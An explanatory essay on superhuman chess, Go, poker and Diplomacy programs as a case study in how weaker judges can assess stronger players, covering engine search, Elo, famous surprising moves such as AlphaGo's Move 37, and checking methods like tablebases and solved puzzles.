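# Superhuman game-playing systems as a test of judging beyond human competence

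## How game programs came to outplay the people who judge them

The best chess and Go programs, called engines, are superhuman, meaning that they reliably beat the strongest human players in ordinary play, though they can still make mistakes. A judge, the person or system that assesses a player's moves, has traditionally been at least as good as the player, as when a teacher corrects a pupil or a grandmaster annotates an amateur's game. A human who judges the best engines is weaker than they are. Researchers who worry about how people will supervise AI systems more capable than themselves are interested in these games, partly because each game ends in an indisputable result.

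### The rules of Go

Most of the evidence comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. An empty point next to a stone along a line is a liberty of that stone. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

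An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. Suppose White has surrounded a black group from outside, so that its only liberty is a single eye. White can play there, because the move fills the last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, White would have to fill both, but the usual rules forbid playing in either one, because the stone would have no liberties and would capture nothing. White can therefore never capture the group, and players call it alive. A group that cannot avoid capture against correct play is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. "Alive" and "dead" are thus forecasts of what would happen if both sides played well. In a capturing race, two opposing groups that each lack two eyes are locked together, and each can survive only by capturing the other. The group with more liberties usually wins.

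The game ends when both players pass. They remove the dead stones and count each side's territory, which is the empty points its living groups enclose. Depending on the rule set, they also count either the captured stones or the stones on the board. White normally receives several points for moving second, plus half a point to prevent draws. A weaker player can take Black and place two or more handicap stones before White's first move.

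### How an engine picks a move

The programmer David Wu created KataGo, a free Go engine that volunteers now help to train. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes a board position as input and has two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are good, and the value head estimates each side's chance of winning. Wu explains in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the network alone plays worse than the full program, which adds a search. The search plays out promising moves on an internal board, runs the network on the resulting positions, and revises the first estimates.

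The search builds a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it tries. Engines of this family choose which branch to extend by a rule of roughly this form (KataGo's own version has refinements):

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here *a* is a candidate move, P(a) is its probability from the policy head, and Q(a) is the average of the value estimates so far for positions that follow it. N is the number of visits made from this position, n(a) is the number that went to *a*, and *c* is a constant. Visits, the number of positions an engine examines by search before each move, are the usual measure of how much it searches. On each pass the program follows the highest-scoring branch to a new position, evaluates it, and updates the averages along that branch. When it has used all its visits, it generally plays the most-visited move.

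Suppose the engine has made 100 visits and *c* is 1. Move A had a policy probability of 0.60, has received 80 visits, and has an average value of 0.50. Move B had a probability of 0.05 and has received 4 visits, but its average value is 0.62. The score of A is 0.50 + 0.60 × 10/81, or about 0.57. The score of B is 0.62 + 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.72. The next visit goes to B, and if its average value stays high, B will overtake A. Search can correct a poor first guess in this way, but the correction has limits because a move with almost no policy probability may get no visits, and the same value head evaluates every position the search reaches.

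Training uses the search to improve the network. In self-play, the program plays games against itself and searches in every position. Since the search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, training adjusts the policy head to predict the search's choices. It also adjusts the value head to predict who won. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for further training. KataGo's public training site lists more than 106 million such games since November 2020. Nobody has to tell the program which moves were good, because the rules determine the winner and training works from that result.

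Wu says a game contains a great deal of information about whether particular moves worked but only one final signal about who won, so a plain version of this training teaches the value head more slowly than the policy head, and with a lot of noise. Wu rebalanced the data to compensate. Human judges also find it difficult to work back from one result to a couple of hundred moves.

### From Deep Blue to KataGo

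Computers beat the top human players at chess before Go, with a different kind of program. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with a formula that its engineers had built with help from grandmasters. This approach didn't work well for Go, because Go has far more moves to consider at each turn and nobody could write down a good formula for who was ahead.

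AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, got around the problem by learning to judge positions, first from human games and then from self-play. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a holder of 18 international titles, and won 4–1. Lee lost the first three games and won the fourth. In one of those three losses, AlphaGo played the famous "Move 37", which commentators could not make sense of. Fortune (2016) reported Lee as saying that the program was not perfect. The following year Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 0–3 to a newer version. DeepMind's AlphaZero then learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules and self-play, without human games.

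KataGo builds on AlphaZero. According to Wu, DeepMind had deliberately left out improvements specific to any one game to show how well the method worked without them, and this left many easy gains for others. One of Wu's first changes let the network combine information from the whole board within a single layer, where AlphaZero's network had to pass it along from point to point. Other developers soon had engines as strong as this. In January 2019 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, then 18, lost to HanDol, a program from a Korean games publisher. Shin told Aju News that "there was a big difference in judgment."

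### Measuring the gap

The usual way to put a number on a difference in strength is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players have d = 0 and E = 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E = 1/1.1, about 0.91. With a gap of 800, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and E = 1/1.01, about 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In a game without draws, the weaker player would win about one game in 11 at the first gap and one in 101 at the second.

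Even playing games therefore becomes a poor way to measure a gap in strength once the gap is large. A professional would have to play hundreds of games, and lose nearly all of them, to distinguish a gap of 800 points from one of 1,000. A handicap gives both sides a chance of winning, and the organisers of a match in Seoul tried this in July 2026.

Shin, by now the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo, taking two handicap stones in each. He chose the terms himself. Before the match, he said that beating an AI on even terms was now impossible, but that three stones would probably favour him and two seemed worth trying (이, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, 2026). Under the time limits given in the same preview, Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds.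 KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, high-end consumer hardware from 2020, with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), it could not compute during Shin's thinking time.

Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, gives computer estimates of his winning chances during the games. He began at 99%. The figure started to fall after move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102, after about 16 more moves by each player. Such estimates come from self-play, so 99% means something like an engine in Shin's position would almost never lose to another engine. The estimate doesn't account for a human playing that side.

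Two days later he won by 4.5 points. He steered the opening into a very long standard sequence in one corner, which took up nearly a quarter of the board by move 53 and left KataGo less room to catch up. At move 160 he cut off some white stones in the centre. His lead on the board grew from 6 points to 8, but his estimated winning chances slipped from 99% to 98% because the position had also become more complicated. They fell as low as 89% before he worked through the complications. The game lasted 290 moves and nearly five hours. In the third game, on 21 July, he mostly avoided fighting and won by 11.5 points to take the match 2–1. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success, and that KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals.

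The win was a real achievement, but the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the grandmaster's two-stone head start, which makes the result easy to misread. Estimates of what the stones were worth range from about 17 to 18.5 points, and the best players often win or lose by only a few. The match shows that the strongest human can beat the engine with a head start of that size when the engine has 20 seconds of computation per move. Nobody involved suggested that he could have won without the stones.

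Three games are also very few. If Shin's true chance in each two-stone game were only 30%, he would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time, so KataGo could still be the favourite at this handicap. Live in the Future's blog post *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* estimates the underlying gap by subtracting Shin's winning margins from an 18-point start. The result is about 13.5 points in the second game and about 7 in the third, and the post suggests that the gap shrinks when the human plays quietly. That may be right, but the post acknowledges that the sample is far too small to test it. Margins are also unreliable evidence, because a player who is safely ahead will often give up points to keep the game simple.

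Handicap games may also understate what an engine could do. KataGo learned mainly from games against an opponent of its own strength, but a player who starts far behind needs to set traps that an equal would see through. Shin said afterwards that KataGo did not take long shots when it was behind. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News says that grandmasters used to beat ordinary chess engines that started without a knight, until someone trained a network specially for such games. Similar training could make a Go engine stronger in handicap games.

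It is unclear how much the time limit mattered. According to KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points, but its ratings come from games between KataGo networks with only hundreds of playouts (roughly, visits) per move. Four graphics cards can run far more playouts than that in 20 seconds, and at that level another doubling probably helps less. Another Hacker News commenter relays an estimate that the engine would be 400 to 600 Elo points stronger in even games. By the formula above, Shin would then win between one game in 11 and one in about 33, which conflicts with his own statement that winning is impossible. Either the estimate is too low or Shin was speaking loosely. On 29 July, eight days after the last game, KataGo's developers released networks that they describe as stronger than all the earlier ones, which made the version Shin beat out of date.

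### Who is stronger, and which move is right

All of these measurements judge only which player is stronger, and that requires no understanding of the moves. A spectator who knows nothing about Go can count wins, and the Elo formula contains no term for the quality of play. The results are ground truth, meaning they are correct regardless of the judge's opinion, and more games make the ranking more reliable. But the ranking covers only the kinds of opponent that took part. A program too weak to beat decent amateurs has defeated KataGo, which no one would expect from a ranking by overall strength.

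Judging whether a particular move is right is a different and much harder task. Strictly, a move is an error if it worsens the result that perfect play would reach, but nobody knows what perfect play is on a full-sized board. Wu believes that the largest board with a complete proof is 5×5, or possibly 5×6. On 7×7, KataGo found a line one point better for Black than the solutions people had been working out since the 1990s, but Wu still regards it as a very good guess, not a proof. On 9×9, KataGo at first kept finding refutations of its own analysis. The final score of a real game doesn't establish whether a particular move was right either. Shin's loss in the first game shows that he went wrong somewhere, but not where, and a player can win despite a bad move.

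In practice, people consult an engine. Korean professionals use KataGo more than any other program in training, and it also supplies the live graph of winning chances on the Korean channel Baduk TV. This works well for human games, but when KataGo judges its own move, any error in its value head is likely to affect both the choice of move and the evaluation. Human opinion is a weak check on KataGo. A 2022 study cited by Live in the Future found that Shin chose KataGo's preferred move 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5% for professionals. Even the most engine-like professional in the study therefore differed from the engine in most positions. Many of those differences must be harmless, because several moves are often about equally good, but the percentage doesn't show which ones were mistakes.

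Strong players therefore tend to judge an engine's moves by its reputation. 羊城晚报 remarks that when an engine starts a fight, or leaves an unsettled group of stones undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready, and that this affects both the opponent's nerves and the choice of strategy. The opponent has inferred from the engine's record that the move is sound. That inference is usually reliable, at least in the kinds of position from which the record comes.

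## Moves that experts could not evaluate when they were played

When AlphaGo met Lee Sedol in March 2016, its only public match against a professional had been a 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European champion, whose world ranking was far below Lee's. Commentators therefore had little evidence of its strength, and when it played a strange move, they had to decide on the spot whether the move was deep or wrong. Experts have faced the same problem with programs for chess, poker and the board game Diplomacy. They mistook some good moves for errors and some errors for good moves, and these misjudgments took anywhere from a few minutes to several years to discover.

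### Move 37

Go players count lines from the edge of the board. Stones on the third line are good for enclosing territory, and stones on the fourth are good for influence over the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. It usually targets a stone on the third line, so it lands on the fourth. About an hour into game 2, AlphaGo played one on the fifth line. This lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line, which teachers had always said was too much to give away.

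David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, recalls that some players suspected the human operator, who placed the stones for the program, of putting one in the wrong place. His recollection appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects accounts from people who had watched AI systems do unexpected things. One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. The people who had built the program could not judge the move any better. Their colleague Lucas Baker, who was explaining the match to staff in DeepMind's London office, paused and then tried to work out the reason for the move aloud. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, says they spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go.

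Fan Hui also found the move odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he said, and called it beautiful. He had spent five months playing against AlphaGo as an adviser to the team, which is probably why he understood the move so quickly.

After the match, Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The part of AlphaGo that suggested moves had first learned to predict human experts' moves (Silver, 2016). The estimate measures only how unusual the move was, so a terrible move could have received the same figure as a brilliant one.

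Lee lost the game. According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, while the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, adds that about a hundred moves later, the stone from Move 37 was in exactly the right place to win the game. This is fairly weak evidence, because a stone near the middle of the board often turns out to be useful.

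Better evidence came in December 2019, nearly four years after the game, from a stronger engine, KataGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo learned by methods similar to AlphaGo's, so the two programs could in principle share a mistake. But KataGo's developers trained it separately, and the move's fame would not have affected its choice.

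Some of AlphaGo's later novelties have been checked less well. In one game it put six stones along the second line, which according to a Go saying brings "only defeat", and got just four points of territory for them. But it kept White's stones apart, gradually wore down White's influence and won. It also invaded corners very early, which textbooks had long discouraged because the standard sequence gives the opponent too much strength on the outside. AlphaGo left out some of the exchanges in that sequence. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes the program's opening novelties as sound on deeper inspection, but DeepMind was assessing its own program. The outside support it could offer at the time was that a few professionals had tried the new moves, one of them in a game he won. Many more have taken them up since.

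### Sacrifices in chess

Chess players assign the pieces rough values of 1 for a pawn, about 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Someone who gives up a piece normally expects to win it back soon or to attack the king. AlphaZero would give up a pawn, or sometimes more, for a much vaguer benefit, such as freer movement for its other pieces, which could take dozens of moves to appear. Its training did not include the piece values, so a missing pawn mattered only to the extent that it changed who won. Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the time, used a formula written by its programmers that gave material heavy weight.

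No grandmaster had to judge these sacrifices during the games. DeepMind released the first games in December 2017 together with the results, so people who admired a sacrifice already knew that it had worked. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) quotes Silver as saying that AlphaZero shows "the essence of creativity", but such praise is much easier to give once the system has won.

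The doubts at the time were mostly about the match itself, because Stockfish had exactly one minute per move. A year later DeepMind published a longer match, with more normal time limits, in the *Science* paper that prompted Somers's *How the Artificial-Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games* (2018). AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is good evidence that its style of play works, but not that any particular sacrifice was correct, since some may have worked only because Stockfish defended badly.

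### Overbets in poker

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals in January 2017. In this game, players can bet any amount up to all the money in front of them. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown, one of the program's creators, says people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet many times the pot. In Brown's example, it bets around $10,000 into a $100 pot. Strong players had ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players who bet all their money for no reason. Against Libratus, they would sit for five minutes with the second-best possible hand, unable to decide whether to call.

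Some arithmetic shows why the decision was so hard. If Libratus bets 100 into a pot of 100, a caller risks 100 to win 200 and must win more than one time in three to profit. If it bets 10,000, the caller risks 10,000 to win 10,100 and must win almost half the time:

10,000 / (10,000 + 10,100) ≈ 49.8%

Suppose Libratus makes the huge bet only with the best possible hand or a worthless one. An opponent with the second-best hand beats all the worthless hands and loses to all the best ones. With the normal bet, Libratus can add up to 50 bluffs to every 100 strong hands before calling becomes profitable. With the huge bet it can add 99, so it can bluff nearly twice as often.

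The quality of an overbet depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other hands, which nobody can see from a single hand. A reckless bet can also be hard to answer, so Brown seems too generous when he says that you know you're playing good poker when opponents struggle with a decision. The match was a better test. It lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, and the organisers used mirrored deals to cancel out much of the luck. Every evening the professionals received a log of all the cards Libratus had held that day, including those they would normally never have seen. They still lost by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, which is a very large margin. This shows that the whole strategy was strong, not that the overbets were, but the professionals picked out the overbets as one of the main things they wanted to copy.

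### A naval Germany

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War and reveal their orders for armies and fleets at the same time. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version in which the players can't talk to each other. Germany is traditionally a land power, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets early and sent them against Scandinavia. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on another of Meta's Diplomacy programs, told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely unintuitive. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan left its western border weak and depended on France not attacking.

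Most of the French players didn't attack. Zijlstra says they had the chance but thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, the two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

These results are less conclusive than the ones in chess or Go. Diplodocus did well as Germany against the people it met, partly because they misjudged it, and it might do badly against French players who had learned to attack. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players could raise their average score with the full opening, but he doesn't play it himself because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Even if he is right about the average, avoiding the opening may be reasonable if he wants consistent results.

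### Winning chance and margin

A similar difference in aims explains why AlphaGo's play often looked weak when it was ahead. It would pass up points that any professional would have taken, and its lead would shrink.

AlphaGo's training rewarded winning regardless of the margin, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by 50. Suppose one move wins 95% of the time, usually by a point or two, and another wins 90% of the time, usually by 15. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the first, but a spectator who counts territory sees it give up more than ten points for no apparent gain.

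But some of these moves gave up points without making the win any safer. The American professional Michael Redmond, who reviewed games that AlphaGo had played against itself, often found the winning side giving away points very late. It might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left and finish ahead by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The likely explanation is that when every reasonable move is almost certain to win, the program's estimates for them are nearly the same, so small errors in the estimates decide which one it plays.

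Professionals can count the last stage of a game very accurately, so they were right that these moves lost points. To judge the moves, they also needed to know the program's objective, which DeepMind had published in January 2016, before the match with Lee began. The games confirmed that objective, because AlphaGo gave up points in this way and still won.

AlphaGo was trained to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin, so it could give up points when it was ahead. Its half-point win over Ke Jie in their first game in 2017 therefore doesn't mean that Ke nearly won. KataGo's developers discouraged this kind of play by also giving their program a small incentive to score points.

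The same objective produces a different kind of strange move when the program is behind. If every sensible move loses, the best remaining chance may be a move that works only if the opponent blunders. Someone who doesn't know that the program's estimate of its winning chances has dropped may find such a move senseless or take it for another Move 37.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4, and Lee, playing White, needed something drastic. With move 78 he wedged a stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo made a mistake in its reply, move 79.

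AlphaGo's own evaluation didn't reflect this for some time. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) relays Hassabis's tweets from during the game, which said that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's winning chances was still about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that baffled observers. The Verge reported that commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually succeed, which was reasonable because they had seen such strategies succeed all week. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

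At first, the experts thought Lee had won because his move was brilliant. Redmond called it "really brilliant", and professionals named it "God's Touch", according to a University of Toronto interview with a member of the AlphaGo team. By the next day Redmond had changed his mind. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that after careful review Redmond was convinced move 78 didn't work. A correct reply would have dealt with it, but AlphaGo didn't find one. If Redmond was right, the experts had also overrated a human's move.

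It was harder to establish why AlphaGo went wrong. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that Silver cancelled the team's plans for the next day so they could look for a bug, but they found none. The rarity of move 78 may be part of the answer. Google puts the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Move 37. In the usual search formula, with *c* set to 1, an unvisited move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 visits to the position. The search would hardly have explored move 78, so AlphaGo was probably unprepared for it.

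That can't be the full explanation, however. When AlphaGo chose move 79, Lee's stone was already on the board and the search started from there. The estimate still stayed near 70%, so the program must also have misjudged the positions that followed. The team later suggested that the answer might have been too deep in the search tree, or that the training games had included too few similar positions. They said a newer version had fixed the problem.

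Nobody established at the time whether AlphaGo's move 48 in game 5 was a mistake. AlphaGo played it early in the game, and to Redmond it looked like another mistake in the style of game 4. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) leaves open whether it was an error or an original idea that worked. Lee resigned after 280 moves, but AlphaGo's win did not show which description was right.

### Deep Blue's random move

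In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was clearly losing to Kasparov when a bug caused it to play a rook move that made no sense on its 44th move. Kasparov won a move later. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explains in the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that the program had been calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a completely different one and "played a random move."

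Campbell says he heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic behind the rook move. In the second game Kasparov resigned in a position that, according to analysis that night, he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that the rook move had led Kasparov to overestimate the machine, and so to assume it would never allow a draw. The story became widely known in 2012, 15 years after the match, when Nate Silver told it in *The Signal and the Noise*.

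The account of the bug is fairly solid because it comes from someone who worked on the program. The claim that it affected Kasparov is a guess, and Campbell himself says he doesn't know whether it's true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, speaking with his permission, told Foo that Kasparov considers the idea ridiculous and says the move had no influence on him.

Greengard blames the second game. Kasparov had set a trap that computers normally fell into, and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Later it made a bad move that allowed a draw, but Kasparov no longer believed it would leave him such a chance, and he resigned. Greengard says Kasparov might have tried for the draw against a human, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt." In this account, too, an expert gave a bad move too much credit, but it was a different move, and he trusted it because of an earlier good one. A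 draw would have given Kasparov another half point in a match that he lost by one point.

Journalists have often confused the two games. Finley, in *Wired* in 2012, says the bug produced a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had praised as "incredibly refined", and TIME suggests that a glitch may have produced the surprising move in the second game. But Campbell places the random move in the first game, and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says that IBM's team had fixed the bug before the second, so the praised move was probably just a good move.

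The rook move also may not have been an error in the strict sense. Deep Blue was already losing, so the move could not have changed the result of perfect play and only made the loss come sooner. A chess analyst could have seen that the move was pointless, but needed information from inside the program to learn that there was no plan behind it.

### How the moves looked and how they turned out

| Move | First impression | How it turned out | What decided it, and when |
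|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's Move 37 | A mistake, perhaps the operator's | Good | The win that day, and KataGo's analysis nearly four years later |
| AlphaZero's sacrifices | Too expensive by the usual price list | Good as a style | A 1,000-game match, published a year after the first games |
| Libratus's overbets | A habit of bad players | Part of a winning strategy | 120,000 hands over 20 days |
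| Diplodocus's naval Germany | Reckless | Effective against the players it met | Results over many games |
| AlphaGo's slack moves when ahead | Weak | Lost points but not games | The training objective, published before the match |
| Lee's move 78 | Brilliant | Probably unsound, but it won the game | Redmond's review the next day |
| AlphaGo's move 79 | Still winning, by its own estimate | A losing mistake | The drop in its estimate eight moves later, and the loss |
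| AlphaGo's move 48 in game 5 | A mistake, or possibly a new idea | Unclear | Nothing at the time |
| Deep Blue's rook move | Possibly a deep plan | Random | An engineer's account, widely known after 15 years |

An expert's surprise at a move doesn't show whether the move is good or a mistake. By AlphaGo's estimate, a human was equally unlikely to play move 37 or move 78, yet move 37 was good and move 78 probably wasn't. Experts' later judgments were often better than their first, but by then they had more information, such as a finished game, or time to analyse the position. When anyone did establish whether a move was good, they used evidence other than the expert's first opinion. The quality of that evidence varied a great deal, with thousands of poker hands providing much stronger evidence than one win at Go.

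These are also the famous cases, remembered for their dramatic outcomes. Nobody has kept a list of all the odd engine moves that turned out slightly worse than the obvious alternative, so a judge can't use the table to estimate how likely the next strange move is to be a mistake.

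## What a weaker judge can still check

A judge checking a stronger player's moves faces what software testers call the oracle problem, which is the lack of an oracle, or source of correct answers, to check against. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), Méndez and colleagues ask how a tester can claim that an engine's evaluation is wrong if the engine plays better than any tester. Judges can partly get around this problem in several ways without playing as well as the engine.

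### Counting results

The simplest check uses only wins and losses. Suppose an engine plays *n* games and loses none. If its true chance of losing each game is *p*, and the games are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean games, the judge can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 0.3%, and after a million, below about 3 in a million.

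But *p* is the loss rate against those particular opponents, playing the way they did. If a flaw turns up in one ordinary game in ten million and always makes the engine lose, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in a million ordinary games, because (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90. An opponent who learned to steer the game into the flaw could still beat the engine nearly every time. The million games without a loss would be no evidence against this, because nobody in them was trying to reach the flaw. More games of the same kind only tighten the bound on how often it turns up by accident. Finding out whether it can be produced on purpose requires searching for it, for example by training an opponent to do so.

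*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example from NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. A neural network trained in the style of AlphaZero won all 1,000 of its games against an older type of program, which implies a loss rate below 0.3% against that program by the rule of three. The researchers then made small changes to positions from 20 of the network's games against itself. In half of those games, they found a position where the network made a mistake serious enough for the older program to confirm.

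### Positions with a known answer

A judge can look up the correct result for some chess positions. An endgame tablebase lists every position with only a few pieces left and the result of perfect play from each. Programs build it backwards from checkmate. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and lost if every move leads to one the opponent wins. When the program can find no more wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws. Free tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The chess site Lichess put them online, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, so even a beginner can check whether a superhuman engine has made a mistake in one of these positions.

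*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The test covered every position where a wrong move was possible in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, about 20.7 million positions. A move counted as a mistake only if it worsened the result under perfect play, so winning slowly was not a mistake.

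When Leela's strong network chose moves from its policy head alone, it made about 47,600 mistakes, or one in 435 positions. With 400 visits per move it made 714, or about one in 29,000, and none with three pieces on the board. More than half of the 714 came from endgames in which each side had a king and one pawn. In queen against rook, the policy head made more mistakes at distances from mate that had fewer positions. This fits the idea that networks learn rare positions badly, but the researchers hadn't counted how often each kind came up in training.

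Search usually corrected the network's mistakes, but sometimes it replaced a correct first choice with a wrong one. In one position the policy head gave a slightly higher probability to the winning pawn move, while the value head gave a higher estimate to a king move that only draws. With up to 1,600 visits, Leela played the king move. It settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700 visits, when the search had gone deep enough to confirm the win.

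Nobody can build a tablebase for full-sized Go, but some endgame puzzles are solvable because most of the board is settled and the remaining areas don't affect each other. A solver can work out each area exactly and then combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses 22 such puzzles, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. With 100 visits, KataGo's strong network found a winning move in about 74% of them. More visits raised the success rate at first and then lowered it. In one puzzle only one move wins, and KataGo didn't settle on it in any search tested. It put White's winning chances below 40% for every move.

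These puzzles are artificial, and an error of half a point would rarely matter to a human player, but here it changes the winner, and KataGo was wrong about who was winning. Human experts might have missed these errors too, because the moves look reasonable. KataGo often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere.

Solving a game can reveal how often strong programs make mistakes. Husna and Müller give the example of Awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. When Romein and Bal solved it in 2002, the solution showed that the two best programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

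In other games, too, a full solution lets a judge compare an engine's moves with perfect play. For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four. The standard version matched an exact solver on 78.5% of its moves and made at least one error in each of its 60 test games. The solver gives faster wins a higher score, so some of these errors may not have changed the result. The researchers also trained the programs themselves, so the programs aren't comparable to KataGo or Leela.

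On a 10-by-11 Chomp board, a version of the system that also learned from the solver's answers played 60 games against itself without a mistake. But it chose the wrong move in 6 of 35 positions that the researchers had reached by random moves. A judge who had seen only the games would have found no mistakes, even with the solver's help.

The main limitation of solved positions is that they cover so little of the game. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts chess engines, which play strong moves in any position but can't guarantee they are the best, with tablebases, which are perfect but cover only positions with a few pieces. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and AlphaZero made its long-term sacrifices in positions with far too many for any tablebase. In Go, no solver can handle the position in which AlphaGo played Move 37.

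### A weaker engine as judge

When no exact answer is available, another program can score the moves. Guid and Bratko (2006) did this in *Computers choose* to compare 14 world chess champions, many of whom never met. They used Crafty, an open-source engine, to analyze more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches. For each position, they subtracted Crafty's evaluation of the champion's move from its evaluation of its own preferred move. A lower average difference meant better play.

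José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first. But he tended to get simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came out ahead.

Crafty was rated only about 2620, well below many of the champions. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) objected that the method measured who played most like Crafty, and compared Crafty to a "tone-deaf judge" choosing the greatest composer. Crafty itself would get a perfect score by definition, and engines much stronger than Crafty would tend to score worse the stronger they were. In one of Riis's examples, Crafty marked down a rook capture by Bobby Fischer by 0.41 pawns, although it was the only move that led to a clear win. In another, it marked down a crushing bishop move by Kasparov by more than two pawns and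 did not rank it among its top 20 choices.

Many other readers had also complained that Crafty was too weak, and Guid and Bratko answered them with some arithmetic. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability *p*, the judging program finds it with probability *c*, and there are *n* inferior moves, each equally likely when either of them goes wrong. The program gives credit when both find the best move or when both happen to choose the same inferior one, so the player's measured accuracy is

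p′ = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

If *c* is 0.7 and *n* is 10, players whose true accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% get measured scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The scores are all too low, but the order is right, and the player who is only as good as the program gets no special advantage. The formula keeps the order right whenever *c* is greater than 1/(n + 1), so with ten inferior moves, a program that is right only 10% of the time would still rank the players correctly, given enough positions.

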